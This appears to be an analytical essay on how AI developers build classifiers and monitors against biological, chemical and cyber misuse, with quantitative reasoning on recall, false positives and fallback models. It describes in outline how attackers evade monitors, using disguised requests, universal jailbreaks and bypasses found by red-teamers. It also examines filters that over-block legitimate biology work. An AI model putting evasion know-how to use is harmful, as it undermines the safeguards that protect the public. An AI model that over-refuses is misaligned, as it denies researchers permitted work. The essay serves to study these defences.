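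These lists save developers a lot of argument because specialists have already debated the entries, and a customer can look up in the public text whether a chemical is on Schedule 1. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* gives an example of a rule that most people could apply: help with college chemistry homework, but do not help synthesise Schedule 1 chemicals.

The lists mostly regulate physical things, but a model supplies assistance, and it is hard to tell from a substance's name what kind of help someone wants. A student writing about the Tokyo subway attack and a person trying to repeat it would both mention sarin, so a list of names could not separate them. OpenAI's taxonomy would separate them by the content of the answer.

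A substance can also be dangerous without being listed. Armies used chlorine as a weapon in the First World War, but it is on none of the Convention's schedules, since water treatment and much of industry depend on it. The Convention still bans the use of any toxic chemical as a weapon, whether or not it is listed. A classifier that copies Schedule 1 without that general ban doesn't cover the use of unlisted chemicals, such as chlorine, as weapons.

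Some of the most worrying requests don't name a substance. Advice on evading a DNA supplier's checks is useful for many organisms, and OpenAI puts it in its most restricted class. Similarly, *BioTIER* (2026), a benchmark for biological refusals, puts detailed information about general methods for engineering viruses in a group that a model should give only to verified researchers.

The 2012 US research policy comes closest to a taxonomy of assistance because its criteria include what a scientist plans to do with an agent, such as making it easier to transmit or resistant to vaccines. A 2024 policy widened the range of agents. But these policies are meant for reviewers who have a whole research proposal to read, while a classifier may have only a few messages from someone who has no reason to explain the project.

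Recent proposals sort by function instead. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) ranks types of biological data by how much training an AI model on them would be expected to add to dangerous capabilities. *BioVeil MATRIX* (Provatas, Self and colleagues, 2026) organises the risks from AI systems that carry out scientific work into ten tactical categories and 22 techniques. It also reports that two such systems, Biomni and K-Dense, would assist with dual-use tasks that the underlying models' safeguards blocked. No one could have predicted this from a list of pathogens, because the subject of the request was the same and only the product had changed.

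### How the two-stage monitor works

Using a large model to check every conversation would be slow and expensive, so OpenAI filters in two stages. A small, fast topical classifier flags text about biology. A reasoning model then assigns the answer to a class of the taxonomy, if any applies, and this determines whether the user may see it. The system checks the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

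OpenAI reports recall and precision for each stage. Recall is the share of relevant cases that the classifier catches, and precision is the share of its alarms that are correct.

| Stage | Task | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Topical classifier | Separate biology from everything else | 0.960 | 0.737 |
| Reasoning model, on hard cases | Separate weaponization and high-risk dual-use content from other biology | 0.838 | 0.647 |

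About a quarter of what the topical classifier flags is not biology. This has little effect on users, because a flag only sends the text to the reasoning model for a closer look. Mistakes by the reasoning model are more serious. On the hard cases, it missed about one dangerous example in six, and more than a third of its alarms were false. OpenAI says it deliberately accepted lower precision to catch more dangerous content.

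A dangerous text has to be flagged at both stages before the monitor blocks it. If errors at the two stages were independent, the combined recall would be

0.960 × 0.838 ≈ 0.804,

so the monitor would catch about 80 dangerous texts in 100.

The assumption of independence has little effect on the combined figure. The figure would be 79.8% if the two stages failed on entirely different texts, and 83.8% if the reasoning model would also have failed on every text that the topical classifier missed. Any other pattern of errors gives a result between those two.

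The two recalls come from different tests. OpenAI tested the topical classifier on a sample that resembled everyday traffic, with machine-generated labels. Its recall of 0.960 is for biology in general, including homework, and its recall for dangerous biology could be higher or lower. OpenAI tested the reasoning model on a deliberately difficult set, made up of jailbreaks that an earlier version had missed and borderline cases between high-risk and low-risk dual use. Biology experts labelled these by hand. The reasoning model would probably do better on a typical set of dangerous requests, and could do worse against a new kind of attack. The 80% therefore illustrates how losses accumulate and is not a measurement of the system's performance.

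The 80.4% figure also doesn't show how likely the monitor is to stop a whole weapons project. If an attacker needed ten answers and the monitor had an independent 80.4% chance of catching each one, the chance of all ten getting through would be about one in 12 million. But the chances are not independent when the attacker has a universal jailbreak, the kind of attack developers worry about most, because a jailbreak that gets one answer past the monitor is likely to work on the next.

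Anthropic's later classifiers also have two stages, but the first looks for signs of harm instead of a topic. In one version Anthropic tested, the first-stage model was about a third the size of the second and passed on roughly 10% of traffic. Together with other efficiency gains, this cut compute to less than a fifth of what a single large classifier would use to check everything. The later classifiers also check each answer together with the question, since an answer can look harmless on its own. In red-teaming, a classifier that did this had fewer than half as many serious vulnerabilities per attempt as the older setup, which used separate classifiers for the question and the answer.

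OpenAI's "Biological and Chemical" risk category covers both kinds of weapon, but the first stage of the 2025 monitor, as OpenAI describes it, passes on only text related to biology. A conversation purely about making a nerve agent should therefore never reach the reasoning model, whose taxonomy has only biological classes. This is an inference from the published description, and some chemical conversations may have got through as false alarms. The monitored model's own training and OpenAI's account enforcement would still apply. Even so, anyone who took "safeguards for High biological and chemical risk" to mean that the monitor covered chemistry was probably wrong.

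### What changed in later OpenAI models

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), published three weeks after the ChatGPT agent card, kept the same taxonomy. It also reused the monitor without testing it again and reprinted the earlier figures.

OpenAI had found that training a model either to help fully or to refuse works badly for dual-use subjects, where a general answer may be safe and a detailed one dangerous. Its main change was to introduce "safe-completions", a form of training that rewards the most helpful answer the policy allows and focuses on whether the answer is safe instead of what the user seems to intend. On the hard prompts from biology specialists, GPT-5's reasoning version responded safely 92.1% of the time, compared with 82.9% for the older o3 model.

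Reusing the monitor was reasonable, since it reads text and doesn't depend on which model wrote it. But the old figures may be a poor guide to its performance with GPT-5, because a model trained to be as helpful as the policy allows could produce more answers near the line between low-risk and high-risk biology. OpenAI had included such cases in the monitor's test because they were difficult.

GPT-5 was also OpenAI's first model rated High for biological capability that outside developers could build into their own products. OpenAI may see only a developer's account, not the thousands of people using the product. OpenAI therefore added an identifier that developers can attach to each end user, so it can trace repeated biological requests to one person and block that person without blocking the developer's other users. It may also hold back an answer to a flagged user until the monitor has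 finished checking it.

By July 2026, OpenAI was treating all three GPT-5.6 models as High in cybersecurity as well as in biology and chemistry. According to the security vendor NeuralTrust, the two-stage monitor remained, with a first stage that flags cyber or biological content. Two of the models, Sol and Terra, also gained classifiers that read the model's internal activations and can pause an answer while a separate check determines whether it may continue. *GPT-5.6 Lands in Limbo*, an article about the launch, however, includes chemical information among the things the first stage looks for. If that is right, OpenAI has closed the gap at the first stage, but the second stage would need chemical classes too. OpenAI says an August update to two of the models kept the same safeguards.

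### Toxins and the "self-replicating" test

Toxins are poisons that living things produce, but they act like chemicals, and institutions classify them differently. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists ricin in Schedule 1, and the US also regulates it as a select agent, alongside viruses and bacteria. FAR.AI, a research organisation that tests AI safeguards, puts toxins under biology.

OpenAI's high-risk dual-use class covers self-replicating agents, which on a plain reading excludes toxins. This fits its threat model, where the central case is a respiratory virus and the worst outcome is a pandemic. Help with a toxin could still fall in the weaponization class, but that class is for assistance with almost no legitimate use. Detailed help with purifying a toxin for medical research therefore seems to fit neither class.

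OpenAI's own testing did not follow this line. To find out whether ChatGPT agent would help novices, OpenAI quizzed people without a biology background on producing two biological threats: anthrax, which is caused by a bacterium, and abrin, a plant toxin similar to ricin. The company evidently regarded a toxin as relevant to biological risk. The full taxonomy may deal with toxins in a part that OpenAI has not published.

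Legal lists differ in what they include, so borrowing one would not settle which substances a filter should cover. Abrin is a US select agent but, unlike ricin, is not on the Chemical Weapons Convention's schedules. Read literally, Anthropic's prototype constitution therefore covered ricin but not abrin, although the two poisons are closely similar.

The word "self-replicating" is also too broad on its own. Brewer's yeast and the harmless bacteria in school laboratories replicate themselves, and helping someone grow them is "propagation". OpenAI presumably does not want its model to withhold detail from home brewers. The reasoning model therefore has to judge whether an organism could be a threat and whether the help is meaningful, even though the criterion looks like a clear biological fact.

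### Harmless pieces that add up

A taxonomy is used to classify answers one at a time, so an attacker may be able to combine allowed answers into something dangerous. OpenAI lists this among its remaining risks, including the case where the harmless information comes from several sessions. It judges the risk to be low, based on the novice quizzes.

In those quizzes, participants first had an hour with search engines and other resources but no language model, then an hour with ChatGPT agent available as well. The average score on abrin was 44.7% without the agent and 50.5% with it. On anthrax, it was 37.8% without the agent and 36.9% with it. The study was designed to detect a large effect, and OpenAI found no evidence of one.

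This is reasonable evidence that a novice could not get a lot of dangerous help from the product in an hour. It is much weaker evidence about whether an attacker could collect small pieces of help over weeks or months, the timescale in OpenAI's own threat model, because the quiz lasted only an hour. The design could also have missed a moderate effect.

A classifier that reads the whole conversation can catch a user collecting harmful information in pieces within it. If the pieces are spread over several sessions, the company has to monitor the account, and no company can tell on its own that a user got half the answers from a competitor. OpenAI says that GPT-6 Astra, released in 2026, responds more safely than its predecessor when the danger comes from the wider context instead of an explicit request. That should help, but only with context the model receives.

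### When experts disagree about the label

Recall and precision are calculated against labels assumed to be correct. OpenAI acknowledges that specialists do not fully agree on dual-use technology, so its policy may conflict with some experts' views. It errs on the side of caution and accepts that the model will refuse some harmless questions.

When experts disagree about how to label test examples, a filter's measured recall can change even though the filter hasn't. In a hypothetical test, experts label 100 examples as dangerous and a monitor catches 84 of them, so recall is 84%. If a second panel decides that ten of the 16 missed examples were acceptable, recall rises to 84 out of 90, or 93%. The effect would be strongest in a test set with many borderline cases, such as the one OpenAI used for its reasoning model.

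In *AI Security Leaderboard*, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) at FAR.AI wrote 180 technical requests for a jailbreak test, 36 in each of five domains. They wanted the requested information itself to be harmful, so that removing a stated bad intention would not make the request innocent. Two experts rated each request on whether it was scientifically feasible, harmful beyond ordinary dual-use concerns, and possible to rephrase so that it sounded benign.

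The experts largely agreed in biology, cyber, and the combined radiological and nuclear domain. They agreed less in chemistry and explosives, where their ratings for feasibility and harm were more mixed. Timm and colleagues say this is probably because requests in these two domains overlap with legitimate work, so they are easier to read as innocent when they do not state a purpose. In most of the disputed cases, both experts still gave at least a medium rating.

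FAR.AI revised the requests and checked them in another way, by asking the AI models under test whether each request was harmful. The models unanimously labelled almost every request in the two domains as harmful. This supports using the requests in a jailbreak test, because it shows that the models were supposed to refuse them. It is weaker evidence of who was right, because the models were trained by developers who may all lean towards caution.

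A benchmark's boundary for acceptable answers can also differ from a developer's. *BioTIER* counts refusal as the correct response to both its most dangerous prompts and its dual-use research prompts. OpenAI trains its models to give a high-level answer to many dual-use questions, so a model could follow OpenAI's policy and still lose marks. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* found that Sol answered 99% of the safe prompts in *BioTIER* but refused only 66% of the high-risk ones, compared with more than 90% for the best models. A different boundary might explain part of that gap, but weaker safeguards are at least as plausible an explanation, because SecureBio classes high-risk prompts separately from dual-use ones.

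The disagreement over chemistry also makes it harder to extend a biological filter to chemical weapons. The developer would need new rules and training examples, and two qualified reviewers are less likely to agree on how to classify a chemistry request than a biology request. A recall of 0.84 for a chemical classifier would therefore be less certain than the same recall in biology, even if both classifiers were equally good at applying the labels they were given.

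## What does it cost to draw the boundary wide?

A developer that can't reliably separate dangerous questions from harmless ones can still release a model if it blocks both. Anthropic did this with biology when it launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 was the first model in Anthropic's most capable class ("Mythos-class") that anyone could use. When a user asked it about biology or chemistry, a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, usually answered instead.

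Most customers got the new model at once and rarely ran into the filter, but people who worked in biology or chemistry could use very little of the model.

### Claude Fable 5 and the blocked biology questions

According to Anthropic, by June 2026 the narrow weapons classifiers on earlier Claude models covered harmful chemical as well as biological uses. Fable 5 kept these and added classifiers for four broader areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, distillation (copying a model by training another on its answers), and the development of frontier AI models. The AI development classifier covers work such as designing AI chips, because Anthropic worries about speeding up rivals whose safeguards may be weaker.

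In its launch announcement, Anthropic gave two reasons to doubt that the narrow weapons filter was still enough. Well-resourced attackers might want help with very risky biological research, and models had become better at real scientific work. Anthropic's example was a test on adeno-associated viruses, which doctors use to deliver gene therapies. The model had to predict how a genetic change would affect the way the virus's outer shell assembles. It beat specialised protein models without any training for the task, and the same skill could help someone design a dangerous virus.

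Another test paired six biologists with AI specialists and gave each pair 16 hours to plan a defence against an imaginary engineered crop disease. Three of the biologists specialised in plant diseases. Two of the other three pairs outscored all three pairs with a plant disease specialist on both scientific quality and feasibility. Graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI. The sample was small, and no pair worked without the model to test that estimate. Still, the result was relevant to CB-2, Anthropic's threshold for models that can replace scarce weapons experts. Anthropic decided that the model fell short of CB-2 but called this "a much less clear and obvious judgment than with previous models".

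The concern about expert teams helps explain why the filter had to be so wide. A beginner trying to make a known weapon will probably ask a recognisable weapons question eventually. But according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), sophisticated attackers know how to disguise dangerous tasks as ordinary research. A classifier that flags only weapons questions could miss most of what such a team asks.

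The other reason was that, by Anthropic's estimate, waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the general release by weeks or months. Anthropic knew the broad filter would frustrate biologists but chose it anyway because misuse could be catastrophic.

The filter quickly drew complaints. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, objected that it sent a "(sometimes comically) broad range" of biology questions to Opus 4.8. The filter also withheld valuable help with drug design. Anthropic reported that its own protein designers had sped up parts of that work about tenfold with Claude Mythos 5, the same model as Fable 5 but with fewer safeguards. They found strong drug candidates for nine of the 14 proteins they targeted. Anthropic didn't say how much of this Opus 4.8 could have done, so the loss to outside researchers is hard to estimate.

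Some beneficial research can't avoid dangerous material. Anthropic gives the example of live vaccines, whose makers have to grow the pathogen they want to protect against. It also mentions captopril, a blood pressure drug that scientists developed by isolating toxic components of snake venom. A wide filter would do the most harm during an outbreak, when public-health researchers urgently need to know how a pathogen spreads and what might stop it. A cautious classifier is likely to block those questions.

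Anthropic published much more evidence about the strength of its cyber filter than about its new biology filter. For the cyber filter, an outside bounty programme produced no universal jailbreak in more than 1,000 hours. Outside red-teaming organisations had found none that worked on long tasks, though the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test. Another partner found that Fable 5 complied with none of the partner's single-message harmful requests, with or without 30 publicly known jailbreak techniques. The launch announcement explains why the model's abilities are worrying, which is a reason to have the broad biology and chemistry filter, but it gives no equivalent evidence that this filter is hard to break.

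On 7 August Anthropic announced a narrower biology classifier. The company had rewritten the classifier's constitution to describe harmless uses in more detail, consulted experts and retrained the classifier. In Anthropic's tests, biology-related fallbacks dropped by about 85%. Fable 5 could now explain lab results, discuss symptoms, teach biology and give doctors more help with clinical work.

Requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to a less capable model, by then Claude Opus 5. Anthropic acknowledged that Fable 5 was not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. The update therefore helped patients, students and doctors much more than the researchers who had the most to gain from the model.

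The 85% figure measures how much less often the filter interrupts people, not how many dangerous requests it misses. Anthropic says it checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research content, but gives no rate, so the announcement doesn't show whether it misses more than the old one did. If it does, some of the added convenience for users came from weaker protection. If not, at least 85% of the earlier fallbacks added no protection.

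The biology filter has changed little since then. Anthropic released Fable 5.1 in September with the same biological safeguards as Fable 5, again because it judged the model highly capable but below CB-2. Fable 5.2 followed on 9 November. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports from the system card that this model also stayed below CB-2. Graders estimated that one set of research plans made with Fable 5.2 would have taken 15 working days without it, compared with 8.4 for plans made with Opus 5.5, but no plan scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. Mowshowitz agreed with the decision but wanted Anthropic to explain what result would have crossed the threshold. Researchers also can't tell what evidence would lead Anthropic to widen or narrow the filter.

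| Release or update in 2026 | Biology and chemistry | Cybersecurity |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, June | Most requests go to Opus 4.8 | Offensive tasks and ambiguous ones, such as finding vulnerabilities, go to Opus 4.8 |
| Fable 5 relaunch, July | No change announced | A new classifier blocks a reported bypass and flags more harmless coding |
| Fable 5 update, August | Everyday, educational and many clinical questions get an answer; dual-use research goes to Opus 5 | No change announced |
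| Fable 5.1, September | Same safeguards as Fable 5 | Users may look for vulnerabilities in source code |
| Fable 5.2, November | Much dual-use work, including virology and drug design, goes to Opus 5 | Exploits, malware and attack tools go to Opus 4.8 |

### What the safety margin is for

Anthropic calls the harmless content it knowingly blocks a "safety margin". The margin exists partly because classifiers make mistakes and partly because attackers disguise their requests.

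Suppose a classifier gives each request a danger score from 0 to 100. A plain request for help with a weapon scores 90, and a student's question about how viruses enter cells scores 45. With a cut-off of 80, the classifier blocks the first and allows the second. An attacker then disguises the weapons request as vaccine research, which lowers its score to 60, and gets an answer. A cut-off of 40 would block the disguised request, but it would also block the student's question.

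The lower cut-off forces the attacker to find a better disguise. It doesn't help if the disguise is good enough to bring the score down to 30, or if a jailbreak makes the classifier treat almost anything as safe. The lower cut-off is therefore most useful against weak and moderate attacks.

A dispute in June tested this idea in cybersecurity. Amazon researchers had found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, write code showing how to exploit one. After learning of the report, the US government imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 12 June. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities, and every model it tested could write the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic concluded that the technique had given access only to borderline work, which its safeguards blocked as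 a precaution. The government lifted the controls on 30 June.

If Anthropic's account is right, the margin worked, because the researchers got past the outer edge of the filter without reaching the most dangerous abilities. Anthropic still trained a new classifier, which blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding and debugging. A margin can grow this way, because once customers or governments treat any breach of it as a failure, the developer has a reason to defend the margin itself and may block still more harmless work around it.

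Better training examples can reduce false positives without raising the cut-off, for instance by lowering the student's score from 45 to 20. Anthropic rewrote its constitution to try to do this for biology. But its diagram of the August update also shows a smaller margin, so some of the improvement may have come from accepting a little more risk.

### False positives in a million conversations

When harmful conversations are rare, even an accurate filter blocks far more harmless conversations than harmful ones. Suppose ten conversations in a million are harmful and the filter catches all ten. The table compares three false-positive rates. Two are flag rates that Anthropic reported on real traffic, 0.38% for its first Constitutional Classifiers and 0.05% for a later version. The third, 2%, is a hypothetical rate for a broader filter.

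| Share of harmless conversations blocked | Harmless conversations blocked | Harmful share of all blocked conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05% | about 500 | 1 in 51 |
| 0.38% | about 3,800 | 1 in 381 |
| 2% | about 20,000 | 1 in 2,001 |

The first figure comes from 999,990 harmless conversations × 0.0005 ≈ 500 blocked by mistake. Adding the ten harmful conversations gives 510 blocked, of which one in 51 is harmful. Even with the most precise filter, about 98% of the people it stops have done nothing wrong, so a developer that banned everyone its filter flagged would ban almost only innocent users.

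Fable 5's launch safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions, or fewer than 50,000 per million. This suggests how much wider the new boundary was than the earlier ones, but the figure isn't directly comparable with the table. It covers all of Fable 5's new classifiers, includes correct flags, and is measured per session, and a session can contain many requests that might each trigger a classifier.

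To judge whether a wide filter is worthwhile, a developer needs to know how many more harmful conversations it catches than a narrow one. Suppose the filter with the 0.05% rate catches eight of the ten and the filter with the 2% rate catches all ten. The wider filter then blocks 19,500 more harmless conversations to stop two more harmful ones, or 9,750 for each. If every wrongly blocked user loses five minutes, users lose about 810 hours for each additional harmful conversation stopped.

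Losing 810 hours is easily justified to stop a harmful conversation that could contribute to a pandemic, but clearly not to stop one that would produce a slightly better spam message. This is one reason a developer might accept a wide boundary in biology and a narrow one for ordinary fraud. But most people who ask a harmful question never carry out an attack, and some of those who would can use another company's model. Both facts reduce the benefit of stopping a conversation without reducing the burden on harmless users.

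An average rate also doesn't show whether wrongful blocks are concentrated in one field. Suppose 5% of conversations, or 50,000 in a million, are about biology. If all 20,000 wrongly blocked conversations are among them, the filter stops 40% of harmless biology conversations and none of the rest. A virologist might find the model useless even though an accountant would notice no problem. Anthropic reported at launch that more than 95% of sessions involved no fallback, which could be true even if almost every biology session were blocked.

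### How fallback reduces the cost

The calculation assumed a user loses five minutes to each false positive. Fallback is meant to reduce that loss by giving the user a weaker answer instead of a refusal. If it cuts the loss to one minute, users lose about 160 hours for each extra harmful conversation stopped, down from about 810. For a question about a blood test, the answer from Opus may be just as good, but a researcher who needs Fable's special abilities still loses most of the benefit.

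How well this works depends on the product. Anthropic's own apps switch automatically and show the user which model replied. Developers who connect to the model directly have to set up the fallback themselves; otherwise the request stops. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models*, the classifiers also read files, search results and saved memories, so text the user never typed can trigger a switch. After a switch, the app stays on Opus until the user changes back, and it may switch again if the flagged request is still in the conversation.

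Users can also pay for requests that are blocked by mistake. Anthropic charges for some requests that it blocks before the model has written anything, including those its biology classifier stops, so a biologist can be charged for a harmless question that the classifier misjudged. Anthropic says that charging makes coordinated attacks on the safeguards harder, and that it does so only in the categories with the fewest false positives.

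Fallback is safe only if the replacement model is less dangerous than the one it replaces, and such a replacement becomes harder to find as the cheaper models improve. On the tests of hacking and protein design listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, the newer Opus 5.5, without safeguards, scored higher than Mythos 5.1, as the table shows.

| Test | Opus 5.5 without safeguards | Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5.2 |
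|---|---|---|---|
| CyScenarioBench (hacking scenarios) | 67.6% | 61.7% | 76.3% |
| Protein design | 82.6% | 79.1% | 85.1% |

Fable 5.2 sends blocked biology requests to Opus 5 and blocked offensive cyber requests to the older Opus 4.8, rather than to Opus 5.5, the best Opus model available. Anthropic doesn't explain the choice, but these scores suggest a reason: Opus 5.5 would give back much of the ability the filter is meant to withhold. If Anthropic keeps using old models as fallbacks, each new Fable release will widen the gap between what users get for blocked and unblocked requests.

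### Different limits for different users

A developer can avoid choosing one boundary for everyone by giving vetted people a version with fewer restrictions. Anthropic does this by releasing Fable and Mythos as a pair. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), Fable is open to everyone, while organisations apply for access to Mythos.

Mythos's permissions vary between groups of users. At the June launch, Anthropic lifted the cyber safeguards for partners in Project Glasswing, a group of cyber defenders and companies that run important software. It planned a separate programme that would remove the biology and chemistry safeguards for a small number of researchers but keep the cyber ones. Retaining those limits what someone could do with a stolen account, and a vaccine laboratory has no obvious need for help with hacking.

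Trusted access works by lowering the base rate of misuse within a vetted group. If vetting removes most people with bad intentions, a flagged request from someone who passed is even more likely to be innocent. The developer can then use a looser filter for that group while keeping the strict one for the public. Anthropic's Life Sciences Verification Program offers verified professionals more permissive biology safeguards on several Claude models, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security teams.

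The new risk is that one bad or compromised account gives an attacker what a jailbreak would have given. An applicant might lie, an employee might misuse access, or a criminal might steal a password. Suppose each vetted account has a one in 1,000 chance of being compromised in a year, independently of the others. With 50 accounts, the chance that at least one is compromised is about 5%. With 2,000 accounts, it is

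1 − 0.999²⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.86,

or about 86%. The number is invented, but it shows why expanding such a programme is a security decision as well as a service to researchers. It also means that monitoring has to continue after the vetting.

Vetting also requires a developer to know who its users are. The June export controls barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone, including users the controls did not bar.

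A wide boundary also reduces customers' privacy. Anthropic requires customers to let it keep their Fable and Mythos conversations for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests and correct false positives. Some businesses have reasons not to allow this. Anthropic is building a system that monitors conversations stored on the customer's own computers, and until it is ready, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention. Anthropic is less likely to spot a pattern of misuse across those customers' conversations.

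Neither a wide filter nor careful vetting protects against theft of the model itself. Anthropic justified its biology filter partly by pointing to states that probably maintain biological or chemical weapons programmes. But it also thought a highly capable state that made a determined attempt could have "a significant chance" of getting Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for example by stealing the model's weights (the numbers that define it). It did not believe states were making this a priority. The filter may still stop less capable groups, and states that would rather use a public account than attempt a theft. But it protects less against the most powerful attackers than Anthropic's stated reasons for it might suggest, and it hinders legitimate biologists whether or not it stops those attackers.

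### Cybersecurity, where defenders and attackers ask the same questions

Ordinary programmers and security staff do potentially dangerous work every day. A company trying to find and repair flaws in its own software may make the same request as an attacker looking for a way to break in, and the correct answer may be the same for both.

Anthropic sorts cyber requests into benign, ambiguous and harmful. It classes building a chain of exploits (code that takes advantage of software flaws) as harmful. It classed finding vulnerabilities as ambiguous when Fable 5 launched, so the filter blocked that too, along with a wide margin of probably benign work. In Anthropic's tests of offensive tasks, the filter stopped Fable 5 from making any progress. Those tests did not include attempts to get round the safeguards, so they measured whether the filter covered the right tasks, not how hard it was to defeat.

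A developer can narrow the boundary for one useful task while widening it for others. With Fable 5.1, Anthropic began to allow searches for vulnerabilities in source code, even though the model was generally better at cyber tasks than its predecessor. Because of that greater ability, Anthropic chose a wider margin for the remaining dual-use work. The filter produced fewer false positives than Fable 5's had at launch, but it was more likely to trigger than Opus 5's.

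With Fable 5.2, requests involving exploits, malware or attack tools still trigger a fallback. Anthropic says the model can help with routine security tasks but warns users to expect "high fallback rates". Security teams can apply through the verification programme to use Mythos 5.2 and less restricted versions of some Opus and Sonnet models. Anthropic also gives every Claude Enterprise customer some of the benefit through Claude Security, which scans a customer's code and suggests repairs for a person to review. The product ran on Mythos 5.1 when that model launched. Customers get the results of a powerful search without open-ended access to the model that runs it.

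OpenAI's cyber safeguards grew with the ratings in its Preparedness Framework. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes existing obstacles to large-scale attacks, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably well-protected targets. It is Critical if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets given only a general goal. OpenAI's policy requires safeguards before it releases a High model, and also during development for a Critical one.

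In February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex, a model built for programming, became the first that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. Alongside it, OpenAI introduced Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme meant to reduce interruptions for security professionals who verified their identity. OpenAI still prohibited verified users from stealing data, creating or deploying malware, and carrying out destructive or unauthorised testing. The owner's consent may be the only difference between authorised testing and an intrusion, and the model usually can't check whether the owner has given it.

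By July the GPT-5.6 models were also rated High, with a monitor that screened for cyber content, and GPT-6 Astra reached Critical in September. Anthropic lists GPT-6 Cyber in its comparison of hacking scores, while most of the other tests use GPT-6 Astra, so OpenAI appears to have a separate version for security work.

Both companies therefore now rely on identity to distinguish users whose requests look the same. Verification is easier for a bank's security department than for a volunteer who maintains widely used free software or a student learning to test systems. The volunteer and the student may have no employer to vouch for them and no contract that proves permission. If the verification programmes favour established organisations, some of the defenders with the least outside help will be left with the strictest filter.

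## Can red-teaming in one domain support a claim about another?

In May 2025, Anthropic relied partly on its public challenge from that February to make the case for the biology classifiers on Claude Opus 4. The challenge had tested earlier classifiers with questions about chemical weapons.

The chemistry classifiers could not have protected Opus 4 against biological misuse, but the method of training classifiers from a constitution might also work for biology. The chemistry results matter for biology only if the method produces similarly strong classifiers in both domains.

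### What the human tests measured

The public challenge ran for a week, and 339 people got past the first of its eight questions. Four people answered all eight, finishing in the last two days. Anthropic estimated that they needed 50 hours on average, and at least 33 each.

Four of the 339 participants succeeded, a rate of 1.2%, but most participants spent far less than 33 hours trying. Anthropic estimated the total effort at about 3,700 hours, an average of 11 hours per person. At most 112 people could have spent 33 hours on the challenge, even if everyone else had spent none. Among those who spent that long, at least 3.6% succeeded.

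Some of the test conditions made the attackers' task easier than a real attack. Participants learned from an automated grader whether an answer was detailed enough, and on the sixth question the successful participants needed at least 40 rounds of this feedback. A real attacker could check an answer only by trying it out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas on a live product it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses. The 33-hour result therefore applies only to these questions and rules, and a real attack could take more or less time.

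The ten questions in the earlier bounty test covered all the CBRN domains. Anthropic invited 405 people and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. Anthropic estimates that the active participants spent between 3,200 and 7,400 hours on the test, and they submitted 113 reports. An answer counted as a success if it had at least half the detail that a model without safeguards would give. Nine reports passed on more than six questions, but none passed on all ten. When Anthropic required the full detail of a model without safeguards, no report passed on more than five.

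The prototype's result was strong, but it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which was too much for a commercial product. Anthropic later built a version for the same domains that refused about 1.74% and stopped more of a sample of the old attacks than the prototype did. But the participants had designed those attacks against the prototype, and they never got to attack the new version.

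### The automated tests in biology

Before releasing Opus 4, Anthropic ran automated tests on the biology classifiers it planned to deploy. These tests connect the older human results to the new system. A case counts as blocked if the classifiers stopped either the request or the model's answer.

| Test | What it contains | Share blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Known attacks | 10,000 examples made by applying known jailbreaks to 25 harmful biology questions | 99.7% |
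| Replay of bounty attacks | Attacks from the earlier bounty that had drawn out detailed answers | 98.3% (older system: 93.1%) |
| WMDP | Public exam questions related to dangerous knowledge | 64.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | Laboratory problems in virology | 72.3% |
| Internal uplift trial | Material from a trial in which people planned a biological attack | 100% |

The test of known attacks comes closest to the claim that Anthropic needed to support. A biology expert wrote the 25 questions to resemble what an attacker would ask. Anthropic removed disguises so complex that even a model without safeguards could not answer the disguised questions. Crediting the safeguards for those failures would have inflated the score.

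However, an average block rate of 99.7% doesn't rule out a universal jailbreak. If Anthropic applied 400 jailbreaks to each of the 25 questions, that would make 10,000 examples. If one jailbreak worked on all 25 questions and every other attempt failed, the classifiers would still block 99.75% of the examples. Anthropic had checked for this with its chemical-weapons prototype and found that no single disguise worked on all ten test questions. It reported no equivalent check for biology.

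The replay test compares the new classifiers with an older system that people had attacked for thousands of hours without finding a universal jailbreak. The older system scored 93.1% and the new one 98.3%, so the new one missed about a quarter as many attacks. This doesn't show that the new system would also withstand thousands of hours of attack, because the comparison favours it. The bounty hunters had spent weeks looking for weaknesses in an early version of the older system, and a different classifier would probably have different weaknesses. Anthropic also doesn't say how many of the replayed attacks concerned biology.

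The last three tests check coverage, meaning whether the classifiers recognise the right subject matter. They do not measure how well the classifiers resist someone trying to get round them. The 100% on the uplift trial shows that the classifiers recognised the kind of request people make when planning an attack, at least when people ask openly.

A perfect score on these benchmarks would be a bad sign, so the two low scores are not necessarily failures. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) set out to measure dangerous knowledge without publishing any. They wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity about knowledge that leads up to the dangerous material, lies close to it or forms one part of it, and removed the most sensitive items. A classifier aimed at the dangerous material itself should let some of these questions through.

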